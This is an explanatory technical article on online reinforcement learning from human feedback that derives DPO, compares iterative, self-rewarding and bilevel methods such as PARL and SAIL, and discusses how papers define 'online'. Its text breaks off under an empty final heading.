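# Self-improving online alignment of language models, and why online RLHF has no agreed formulation

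## RLHF, DPO and what makes training online

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between answers. A person, or a program standing in for one, picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training makes answers like it more probable. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write a rule for one. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the modern form of RLHF to a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues with agents that played Atari games. Researchers applied it to language models from 2019, and it became widely known when OpenAI named it as the training method behind ChatGPT.

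In offline training, the simplest arrangement, all the comparisons between answers exist before training starts. In online RLHF, the model keeps writing new answers during training and an evaluator keeps judging them, so the data changes along with the model. Some variants also let the model judge its own answers, so papers call them self-improving. Researchers have formulated this loop mathematically in several conflicting ways, and some of the confusion comes from the word "online" itself. The mathematics of the offline case is much more settled, and online methods borrow most of it.

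### From comparisons to a reward

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ for any prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$.

RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good responses. The fine-tuned model then writes two responses to each prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. The labeller may be a person, a separate model or the policy itself. The two responses and the labeller's choice form a preference pair. According to Lambert, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT followed.

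Labels are noisy, since two people may disagree about the same pair. The standard way to handle the noise is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It gives each response a hidden number, its reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of preferring one response depend on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

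The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns a reward gap of zero into a 50% chance and a large positive gap into near certainty. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference, so the data can determine only the gaps between rewards. The assumption also rules out cyclic preferences, because no set of rewards can represent a labeller that usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

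Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the labeller prefers A 80% of the time. Solving $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.8$ gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

One may set $r_B = 0$ and $r_A = \ln 4$. Any other two numbers with the same gap would do as well.

Nobody knows the rewards for real text, so developers fit a reward model, a neural network $r$ that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs one number. They minimise the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the winner of a pair and $y_l$ is the loser. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the rewards that make the observed labels most probable.

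### The objective and its solution

The last stage of classical RLHF trains the policy to earn a high reward without moving far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

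*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those in its training data, and a policy trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The derivation that follows needs the penalty, but Lambert notes that many recent reasoning models omit it because their rewards are less prone to over-optimisation.

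The objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra produce it. Fix one prompt. Both terms are averages over responses drawn from $\pi$, so they combine into one, and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy:

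$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Only the first term depends on $\pi$, and it is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the solution. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) call it the target policy in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*.

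In the two-answer example, suppose the reference policy gives A and B 50% each, and $\beta = 1$. The formula multiplies A's 0.5 by $e^{\ln 4} = 4$ and leaves B's 0.5 unchanged. That gives 2 and 0.5, which sum to $Z = 2.5$, and dividing by 2.5 gives A 80% and B 20%. The objective equals 0.92 at this policy. It equals 0.69 both for a policy that always answers A, which gets more reward but has a larger penalty, and for the reference policy itself.

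The policy's 80% matches the labeller's 80% because $\beta$ is 1 and the reference policy is equally likely to answer A or B. In general, the odds of A under the target policy are its odds under the reference policy times $4^{1/\beta}$. With the same reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the target policy would answer A about a million times for every B. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gave A only 10%, the target policy would give A about 31%, even though the labeller prefers A 80% of the time.

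### DPO: the policy as its own reward model

The closed form looks like a recipe, but nobody can follow it directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. The usual way round has been reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses, scores them and nudges the policy towards the better ones. Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter way by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

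$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a formula for the chance of each label in terms of the policy alone. Maximum likelihood then yields the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

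$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model in training. This is the reward-model loss again, with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of a separate network. The quantity $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward: how much more probable training has made a response, on a logarithmic scale. In the example the target policy's implicit rewards are $\ln 1.6 \approx 0.47$ for A and $\ln 0.4 \approx -0.92$ for B. Neither number matches the $\ln 4$ and 0 chosen earlier, but the gap is $\ln 4$ again. As long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, Rafailov and colleagues prove, any reward function has exactly one counterpart of this form with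 the same gaps, so the change of variables loses nothing.

The gradient of the loss shows what an update does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,(u_w - u_l)\Big].$$

Here $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the gradients of the log-probability $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the winner and the loser. A training step moves against the gradient of the loss, so it pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this weight.

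In the two-answer example, the weights also explain where training stops. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy and every pair has weight 0.5. The pairs that A won make up 80% of the data and pull the policy towards A with total strength 0.4, while the pairs that B won pull it towards B with strength 0.1. As A becomes more probable, the pairs A won lose weight and the pairs B won gain it. When the policy gives A 80%, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so both pulls equal 0.16 and the policy stops changing. If the labeller had never chosen B, the pulls would never balance, and the loss would keep falling as the probability of A approached 100%.

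The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the winning and losing responses, so both can fall as long as the loser's falls further. This cannot happen when only two responses are possible, because their probabilities add up to one, but it does happen with real text. Lambert reports researchers' suspicion that the lost probability goes to responses that appear nowhere in the data. The loss also does not depend on who wrote the responses. As a result, the term "DPO" does not specify where the data came from. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this flexibility as an advantage, since developers can train on responses from another model or from an old version of the same one.

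### What "online" can mean

The terms "online" and "offline" have fairly stable meanings in reinforcement learning generally. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an online learner as one that gathers data by acting in its environment and adapts its actions as it goes, and an offline learner as one that has a fixed dataset from the past and no further contact with the environment. In work on language models, however, the terms "lack a unified definition", according to *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024). Papers use them for three separate properties of a training run.

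Training is **online** if the sampler (the model that writes the responses to compare) produces new responses, and the labeller labels them, while the policy trains. It is **offline** if no new data arrives. Whether training is online depends on the set-up, not the loss. DPO began as an offline method, but the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) points out that an offline algorithm works as an online one if its data stream keeps updating.

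Classical RLHF is hard to classify as online or offline. PPO keeps sampling new responses during training, but the reward model that scores them is usually trained on one batch of human labels and then fixed. Gao and colleagues treat the reward model's output as a signal from the environment and call this online. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) classes it as offline, because everything the policy can learn about human preferences was in that first batch. Both descriptions are accurate, since the responses are new but the information about human preferences is not. Such training counts as online under the definition above, with the reward model as labeller, but readers should check which sense a given paper uses.

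Whether data is **on-policy or off-policy** depends on which model generated the responses. Strictly, data is on-policy only if the current version of the policy generated it. *BPO* (2024), a paper on online preference training, therefore treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning, because a run can collect new responses throughout and still train on some from an earlier version. By the same standard, responses from the initial model become off-policy after the first update. Writers on preference tuning often use the term more loosely. According to Lambert, they also apply "on-policy" to responses from the fine-tuned checkpoint that preference training starts from, as opposed to responses from some other model.

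**Continuous or batched** describes how often the sampler is updated to match the policy. Lanchantin and colleagues varied the number of parameter updates, $s$, between sampler refreshes. Training is fully online at $s = 1$ and offline at $s = \infty$, and they also trained models at 5, 10 and 100. Iterative DPO is closer to the offline end because it trains on an entire dataset before using the resulting model to generate a new one, then repeats the process.

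Most methods called "online" work in batches, because switching between writing responses and updating a large model is inefficient. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes its setting as "batch online", with a very large set of new pairs for each policy update, and contrasts it with the textbook procedure of updating after every pair. Kim and colleagues concede in a footnote that the methods they study are, strictly speaking, "only partially online" because they work in batches. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) presents a more extreme case. It modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that scores each response against the average of several responses to the same prompt. The modified version generates responses only four times in 4,096 updates, so some of its data is more than a thousand updates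 old when the policy trains on it.

| Set-up | New responses and labels during training | Age of the responses, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | None | Other models wrote them |
| DPO on responses from the initial policy | None | Grows throughout training |
| Iterative DPO | A new dataset each round | From 0 up to a whole round |
| DPO with a refresh every $s$ updates | A new batch after each refresh | From 0 up to $s - 1$ |
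| DPO with $s = 1$ | At every update | 0 |
| PPO with a frozen reward model | Every few updates, with the reward model as labeller | From 0 up to a few |

### Distribution shift and coverage

There are reasons to doubt that a policy learns equally well from responses of any age and origin, and experiments mostly favour fresh ones. One reason is distribution shift, the mismatch between the responses in the data and those the policy now writes. Some of this mismatch exists before training starts. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used a public set of 170,000 conversations whose responses came from a large model that they could not identify. They first trained their own model to imitate the winning responses, so that the reference policy would at least resemble the data. The mismatch then grows during training, as the policy moves away from whatever wrote the pairs. A reward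 model then has to score text unlike its training data, and a policy trained with DPO may rank every pair in the dataset correctly while writing responses that none of those pairs cover.

Coverage is the related question of how well the sampler's responses represent those the target policy would give. A crude measure is the largest ratio of the target's probability for a response to the sampler's, which Kim and colleagues use as an upper bound on a finer measure. In the two-answer example, this ratio is 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6, so coverage is not a problem. If the sampler draws two answers independently, half of all pairs contain both A and B and so provide a training signal.

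If the reference policy instead gives A only 1% and $\beta$ is lowered to 0.1, the target policy still answers A more than 99.9% of the time, and the ratio is now about 100. Of a thousand pairs drawn from the reference policy, only about twenty contain both answers, enough to estimate the labeller's 80% preference for A with a standard error of nine percentage points. A sampler that tracks the policy as it shifts towards A collects more of these informative pairs at first, and they make up half of its draws by the time the policy gives A 50%. Once the policy gives A 99%, the sampler represents the target well but draws two copies of A nearly every time, so informative pairs are as rare as they were at the start.

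Online training also changes the mathematical problem. DPO assumes a fixed dataset and finds the policy that best explains its labels. When the policy also generates the responses, each update changes which pairs it is trained on next, and the DPO loss has no term for that effect. The 2024 SAIL paper starts from this dependence in its two-level formulation of online RLHF, while most methods in use ignore it and apply the offline loss to each new batch.

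## Where online RLHF methods differ

Methods that apply the offline loss to each new batch can still differ widely. Anyone building an online loop has to decide where the prompts come from, which model writes the responses, who labels them, which loss to use, and how often to replace the sampler and the reference policy. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) classifies variants of its own method by the sources of the prompts, responses and labels. Those three choices are not enough to compare methods in general, because two loops that share all three may still train towards different policies.

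### The five choices

The prompts usually come from a fixed collection, but a language model can also write them. The open-source recipe in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 60,000 prompts from public datasets. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) combined 137,000 prompts from its collected conversations with 369,000 written by a model, which was given about ten good human queries as examples. The policy learned about equally fast from either kind.

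The sampler is usually the current policy, but developers can draw from it in many ways. They can raise the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, or generate many responses and keep only two. They can also use older snapshots of the policy to generate some of the responses. *PILAF* (2025) changes only the sampler. In one of its experiments, all runs start from the same policy and follow the same iterative DPO procedure, and the run with *PILAF*'s sampler ends with the highest reward after subtracting the KL penalty.

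The labeller is often a compromise. Dong and colleagues would ideally have used a representative group of people, but considered human feedback too expensive for open-source projects, so they trained a reward model on public preference data instead. Its labels on new responses contain no new human judgements, yet several groups had found that such labels improve a policy. Dong and colleagues conjecture that a reward model generalises better than the policy, since it only has to judge responses.

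The loss may involve a separate reward model and PPO, or it may train the policy directly, as DPO does. He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, write several direct methods as one loop with interchangeable losses. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), for example, replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared error:

$$\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - 1/\tau\big)^2.$$

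This loss pulls the gap between the two implicit rewards towards a fixed size, $1/\tau$. The gap therefore stops growing even if the labeller always picks the same winner, whereas under DPO it would grow without limit.

Online RLHF methods can update the sampler and the reference policy on different schedules. Updating the sampler changes which responses the policy learns from. The KL penalty is measured from the reference policy, so updating the reference can change the final policy.

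### Iterated reward modelling

The oldest of these designs keeps relearning a reward while it trains a policy to earn that reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. The agent learned from rewards that a neural network predicted. At the same time, a person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair, while the system kept refitting the reward network to all the choices so far under the Bradley–Terry model. The system trained several reward networks and showed the person the pairs on which they disagreed most, although this selection method made results worse on some tasks.

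An agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so comparisons of its early behaviour soon become outdated. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward network captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

Bai and colleagues used the same design for language models of up to 52 billion parameters, with a new round roughly every week. One batch of data went through these steps:

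1. Crowdworkers talk to a deployed version of the model, which offers two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they pick the more helpful and honest one.
2. The researchers mix the new comparisons with the existing ones and train new reward models on the mixture.
3. PPO trains a new policy. The policy writes responses to stored prompts, and a frozen reward model scores them. A very small KL penalty discourages the policy from leaving its starting point.
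4. The researchers deploy the new policy to the crowdworkers, and their next comparisons begin another round.

This procedure runs a fast loop inside a slow one. People label responses between rounds, and the reward model labels responses thousands of times during PPO. Bai and colleagues call it "iterated online RLHF" but note that this use of "online" is unusual, because they train a new model in each round instead of continuing to train the same one.

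They adopted the procedure because their reward models became less reliable at high scores, where data was scarce. The best available policy writes high-scoring responses, so comparing them adds data in that range. But RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, which would also make the new data less varied. To reduce this problem, they deployed several snapshots from different stages of training at once.

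They also tested whether the newer data helped because it was better or because there was more of it. Two training runs used the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only the original data, mostly from models without RLHF training. The other used equal parts of the original data, data from online models, and data from models that generated several responses and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Because the mixture included two kinds of newer data, the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the online data.

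### Iterative DPO

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, proposed iterative DPO for comparison with a loss of their own. It replaces the PPO stage with DPO, although most versions bring back a reward model as the labeller. Starting from a policy $\pi_0$, round $t$ of the basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample $K$ responses to each from $\pi_t$.
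2. Have the labeller choose a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ for each prompt. These pairs form the dataset $\mathcal{D}_t$.
3. Train the next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$, by minimising the DPO loss over a training set $\mathcal{D}$, with that round's reference policy in the implicit reward.
4. Make $\pi_{t+1}$ the sampler and start the next round.

The algorithm leaves open whether the training set $\mathcal{D}$ contains only the newest batch or also earlier ones, and whether the reference stays at $\pi_0$ or moves to $\pi_t$.

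Dong and colleagues ran three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter model, with 20,000 prompts per round. For each prompt, the policy wrote half of its responses at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. The paper's description of the method lists eight responses per prompt, but its description of the data lists sixteen. The reward model scored the responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the preference pair. If the two were identical, the researchers dropped the pair. They trained with DPO for two passes over all the pairs collected so far, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the supervised fine-tuned model as a fixed reference. Each round continued from the previous round's policy, which halved the training time compared with restarting from the fine-tuned model, and they saw no loss in performance.

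Other versions differ in the details. Xu and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt, restarted training from the fine-tuned model, and mixed the new pairs with the original human-labelled ones. They counted ordinary DPO on the human data as the first iteration, so their two iterations included only one round of new responses. The version that Kim and colleagues analyse trains only on the newest batch. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) still describes the same loop of generating responses and selecting the most and least preferred, and notes that repeating both steps takes a lot of resources.

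Online methods also differ, less visibly, in how the labeller turns rewards into labels. Kim and colleagues assume that it picks each winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so the better response sometimes loses. If a reward model simply ranks the responses, the better one always wins. In the earlier two-answer example, random labels lead DPO to a policy that gives A 80% probability, while ranked labels keep pushing the policy towards 100%, and how close it gets depends on when training stops. *REBEL* (2024) addresses a related loss of information by training the policy to match the size of the difference in scores, whereas iterative DPO uses only which response scored higher.

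### The main families

Most other online methods change one or two parts of these designs. In methods that use online AI feedback, a separate language model labels the responses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes self-rewarding methods, in which a single model writes new prompts, answers them and scores its own answers. Game-based methods drop the assumption that preferences come from a reward and treat training as a contest between policies. One of these, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), trains the policy on how often a response beats the policy's own responses. Exploration-based methods encourage the policy to try responses whose quality is uncertain. Dong and colleagues describe several that do this by adding an "optimistic" term to the DPO loss.

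SAIL starts from an ordinary preference dataset and mixes in new data during training, usually no more than 30%. In one variant the policy generates new responses and labels them itself, and in another a reward model labels them. A third variant only relabels responses already in the dataset, so it is not online in the sense of generating new responses.

The table gives typical settings, and individual papers depart from them.

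| Family | Prompts | Sampler | Labeller | Loss | Refresh schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated reward modelling | Human conversations and model-written prompts | Recent policies | People between rounds; a reward model during PPO | Reward-model loss, then PPO | New samplers each round and throughout PPO; fixed reference |
| Iterative DPO | Fixed dataset | Latest policy | Usually a reward model | DPO | New sampler each round; reference fixed or renewed each round |
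| Online AI feedback | Fixed dataset | Current policy | Another language model | DPO or similar | New sampler each batch; fixed reference |
| Self-rewarding | Model-written | Latest policy | The policy itself | DPO | New sampler and reference each round |
| Game-based | Fixed dataset | Latest policy | A model that compares two responses | IPO, SPPO or similar | New sampler each round; reference varies |
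| Exploration-based | Fixed dataset | A policy drawn towards uncertain responses | Usually a reward model | DPO with an added term | New sampler each round; reference varies |
| SAIL | Fixed dataset | The dataset plus the current policy | The policy itself or a reward model, plus the dataset's labels | DPO with added gradient terms | Sampler follows every update; fixed reference |

### The complaint about a missing formulation

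Ding and colleagues complain that work on online RLHF "still lacks a unified conceptual formulation". Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint two years later in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, calling most existing methods "heuristic". They support it with largely the same citations, so it is better read as a restatement than a new survey of the field. Some researchers have adopted SAIL's two-level formulation. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to study unreliable labellers. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it from pairs to rankings of several responses, and its objective reduces to SAIL's when there are only two.

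The complaint is better supported by the lack of agreement about which policy a method is supposed to find, and about whether its objective should account for the policy's effect on its own data. The variety in the table does not justify the complaint by itself, because developers can choose a prompt source or a refresh interval by experiment, as they do a learning rate.

Iterative DPO shows how easily the intended policy can change. With a fixed reference and random Bradley–Terry labels, every round aims at the same target policy, and new data only helps to estimate it. He and colleagues analyse the version that moves the reference to the latest policy. Each round then multiplies the policy by another exponential of the reward, so the rewards add up:

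$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t(x,y)\right),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward learned in round $t$. If every round learns the same reward, $T$ rounds have the same effect as one round with $\beta$ divided by $T$. The KL penalty gradually loses its hold on the policy, which approaches one that always gives the highest-reward response. In the two-answer example, the version with a fixed reference aims at 80% for A in every round. The version with a moving reference aims at 80% in the first round, 94% in the second and 98.5% in the third. Both go by the name "iterative DPO". Game-based methods have yet another aim, a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

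The second disagreement is about the policy's effect on its own data, which SAIL's objective includes and standard iterative DPO leaves out. Ding and colleagues argue that leaving it out causes distribution shift and worse alignment. The omission alone does not imply this, because Kim and colleagues prove that ordinary on-policy DPO, which also ignores the effect, still converges quickly to the target policy if each batch is large enough. Their proof assumes a simplified class of policies and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the result may not hold for real language models.

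### Three tests for a unified formulation

A proposal could put all these methods into one notation without explaining much about them. Three questions help distinguish a useful unification from a relabelling.

1. **Does it recover the existing methods as special cases?** For each method, someone should be able to name the settings that turn the general problem into that method's actual updates. A resemblance between the objectives is not enough. Ding and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, their two-level problem covers every existing approach. Game-based methods are a demanding case, because they do not assume a reward and the SAIL problem optimises one.

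2. **Does it name the policy they converge to?** The answer should distinguish iterative DPO with a fixed reference from the version with a moving one. It should also say what happens when the labeller ranks responses instead of choosing winners at random, and when it is the policy itself.

3. **Does it predict which method will work better?** A useful formulation would let developers choose a sampler or a refresh schedule before paying for the experiment. It would also have to explain some awkward facts about current practice. Lambert reports that several comparisons put reinforcement learning methods such as PPO slightly ahead of DPO and its relatives, yet developers of leading models still use the DPO family extensively because it is simpler. He adds that the data often matters far more than the algorithm. A theory that compares losses but has nothing to say about where the responses and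 labels come from would therefore miss much of what determines the result.

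## Online RLHF as a two-level optimisation problem

Online reward learning is circular. The reward model learns from comparisons between the policy's responses, and the policy is trained to score highly under the reward model. Changing the reward model therefore changes the data it should fit.

The two-answer example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 50% each and $\beta = 1$. If the reward gap between A and B is zero, the optimal policy stays at 50%, and half of the pairs sampled from it contain both answers. A gap of $\ln 4$ in favour of A raises A's probability to 80%, and 32% of pairs contain both answers. A gap of 3 raises it to 95%, and only 9% of pairs contain both. Each candidate reward therefore leads to a different dataset, and some are much less informative than others.

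Iterated reward modelling handles this dependence by training the reward and the policy in turn, holding one fixed while it trains the other. The two-level formulation includes the dependence in the optimisation problem.

### Reward above, policy below

A two-level (or bilevel) problem asks for the best choice when someone else will respond to that choice by solving a problem of their own. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, give the example of a government that sets tax rates to maximise social welfare, knowing that each household will then work and spend as suits it best. In online RLHF, the reward takes the place of the tax rates and the policy takes the place of the households. Ding and colleagues write the problem as

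$$\min_{r}\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_r(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \pi_r = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The upper level is the usual reward-model loss, and the lower level is the usual KL-regularised objective. The only new element is that the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ come from $\pi_r$, the optimal policy for the reward being evaluated. An outside labeller then picks the winner $y_w$.

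### Hypergradients

Gradient descent on $r$ requires knowing how the upper loss changes with $r$. The loss depends on $r$ both directly and through $\pi_r$. A gradient that includes both effects is called a hypergradient, because computing it means differentiating through $\pi_r$, the solution of another optimisation problem.

*PARL* derives it as follows. Let $\nu$ be the parameters of the reward model, $V(\nu, \theta)$ the lower-level objective for a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\theta^*(\nu)$ the best policy parameters for that reward. At the optimum the gradient of $V$ vanishes:

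$$\nabla_\theta V\big(\nu, \theta^*(\nu)\big) = 0.$$

This holds for every $\nu$, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\nu$ must also be zero. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla^2_{\nu\theta} V + \nabla_\nu \theta^*(\nu)\, \nabla^2_{\theta} V = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_\nu \theta^*(\nu) = -\,\nabla^2_{\nu\theta} V\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta V\big)^{-1}.$$

The last formula describes how the best policy changes when the reward changes. It contains the inverse of the Hessian $\nabla^2_\theta V$, a matrix with one second derivative for every pair of policy parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries and would fill about two million terabytes at two bytes per entry. Numerical methods can approximate the effect of the inverse without storing the matrix, but Ding and colleagues warn that these approximations can be arbitrarily bad. The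 formula also assumes that the policy is already optimal for the current reward, so following it exactly would require a complete run of policy training after every small update of the reward model. If several parameter settings give equally good policies, which is common in neural networks, the inverse may not exist.

### Earlier versions for robots and games

Chakraborty and colleagues developed their framework for control tasks and describe it as the first two-level formulation of RLHF. Their algorithm takes a fixed number of policy-gradient steps for the current reward, uses the resulting policy in place of the optimal one, and then updates the reward with an approximate hypergradient. They prove that the average squared gradient of the upper objective shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ reward updates. The proof assumes a unique best policy, an invertible Hessian, and exact values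 for derivatives that a real system would have to estimate from samples.

The method trained a simulated robot to walk, open a door and press a button. It needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods such as PEBBLE, which alternates between reward and policy updates. The labels came from a program that had access to the true reward and was designed to make some mistakes. These results are only weak evidence that exact hypergradients help, because according to the appendix, the implementation used first-order approximations, which avoid the second derivatives.

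Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid the hypergradient altogether. They object that the return in reinforcement learning is not a convex function of the policy, so the derivative of "the best policy" may not be well defined. Their method instead lets the policy be suboptimal and charges for it:

$$\min_{r,\,\pi}\; L(r, \pi) + \lambda \Big[\max_{\pi'} V_r(\pi') - V_r(\pi)\Big],$$

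where $L(r, \pi)$ is the reward-model loss on behaviour sampled from $\pi$, and $V_r(\pi)$ is the lower-level objective. The bracket measures how much value the policy gives up compared with the best policy for the same reward. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy solves the lower-level problem. To keep this shortfall below a tolerance $\delta$, Shen and colleagues need a penalty weight $\lambda$ proportional to $1/\delta$, and a larger weight means more iterations. They also give a second penalty, based on the values of individual actions.

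The penalty's gradient with respect to the reward parameters compares two averages of the reward's gradient, one over the best policy's behaviour and one over the current policy's. Computing it requires no second derivatives, but it does require a nearly optimal policy for the current reward at each step, which would take a lot of computation for a language model.

Shen and colleagues tested the penalty method against Christiano and colleagues' 2017 algorithm on three Atari games. The penalty method scored higher on BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man. Final scores on Seaquest were similar, but the 2017 algorithm was less stable during training. As in the robot experiments, the labels came from the true reward, not from people.

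### SAIL's reduction to one level

In language-model training, unlike in the robot version, the KL penalty gives the lower-level problem an exact solution. Ding and colleagues use this solution to remove the lower level in three steps.

1. **Solve the lower level.** As in the derivation of DPO, the reward $r$ equals the implicit reward of its optimal policy $\pi_r$ plus $\beta \log Z(x)$.

2. **Substitute this into the upper level.** The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, as it does in DPO, and leaves the gap between the two implicit rewards.

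3. **Search over policies instead of rewards.** Any policy $\pi_\theta$ that gives every response some probability is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. The lower-level constraint therefore holds automatically, and nobody has to train a policy to satisfy it.

The result is a single objective to maximise, where $\hat r_\theta$ is again the implicit reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

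Apart from the sign, $J$ is the DPO loss averaged over pairs that the current policy generates instead of over a fixed dataset. Shen and colleagues make the same substitution in a remark about single-step problems and identify the same difference from DPO, but their algorithm and experiments do not use the substitution. Ding and colleagues turn it into a training method for language models.

The reduction is exact, so it solves the hypergradient problem better than an approximation would. However, it requires the KL penalty, because without it a reward no longer corresponds to a single policy with a known formula, and the relation in step 1 no longer holds.

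### Splitting the gradient

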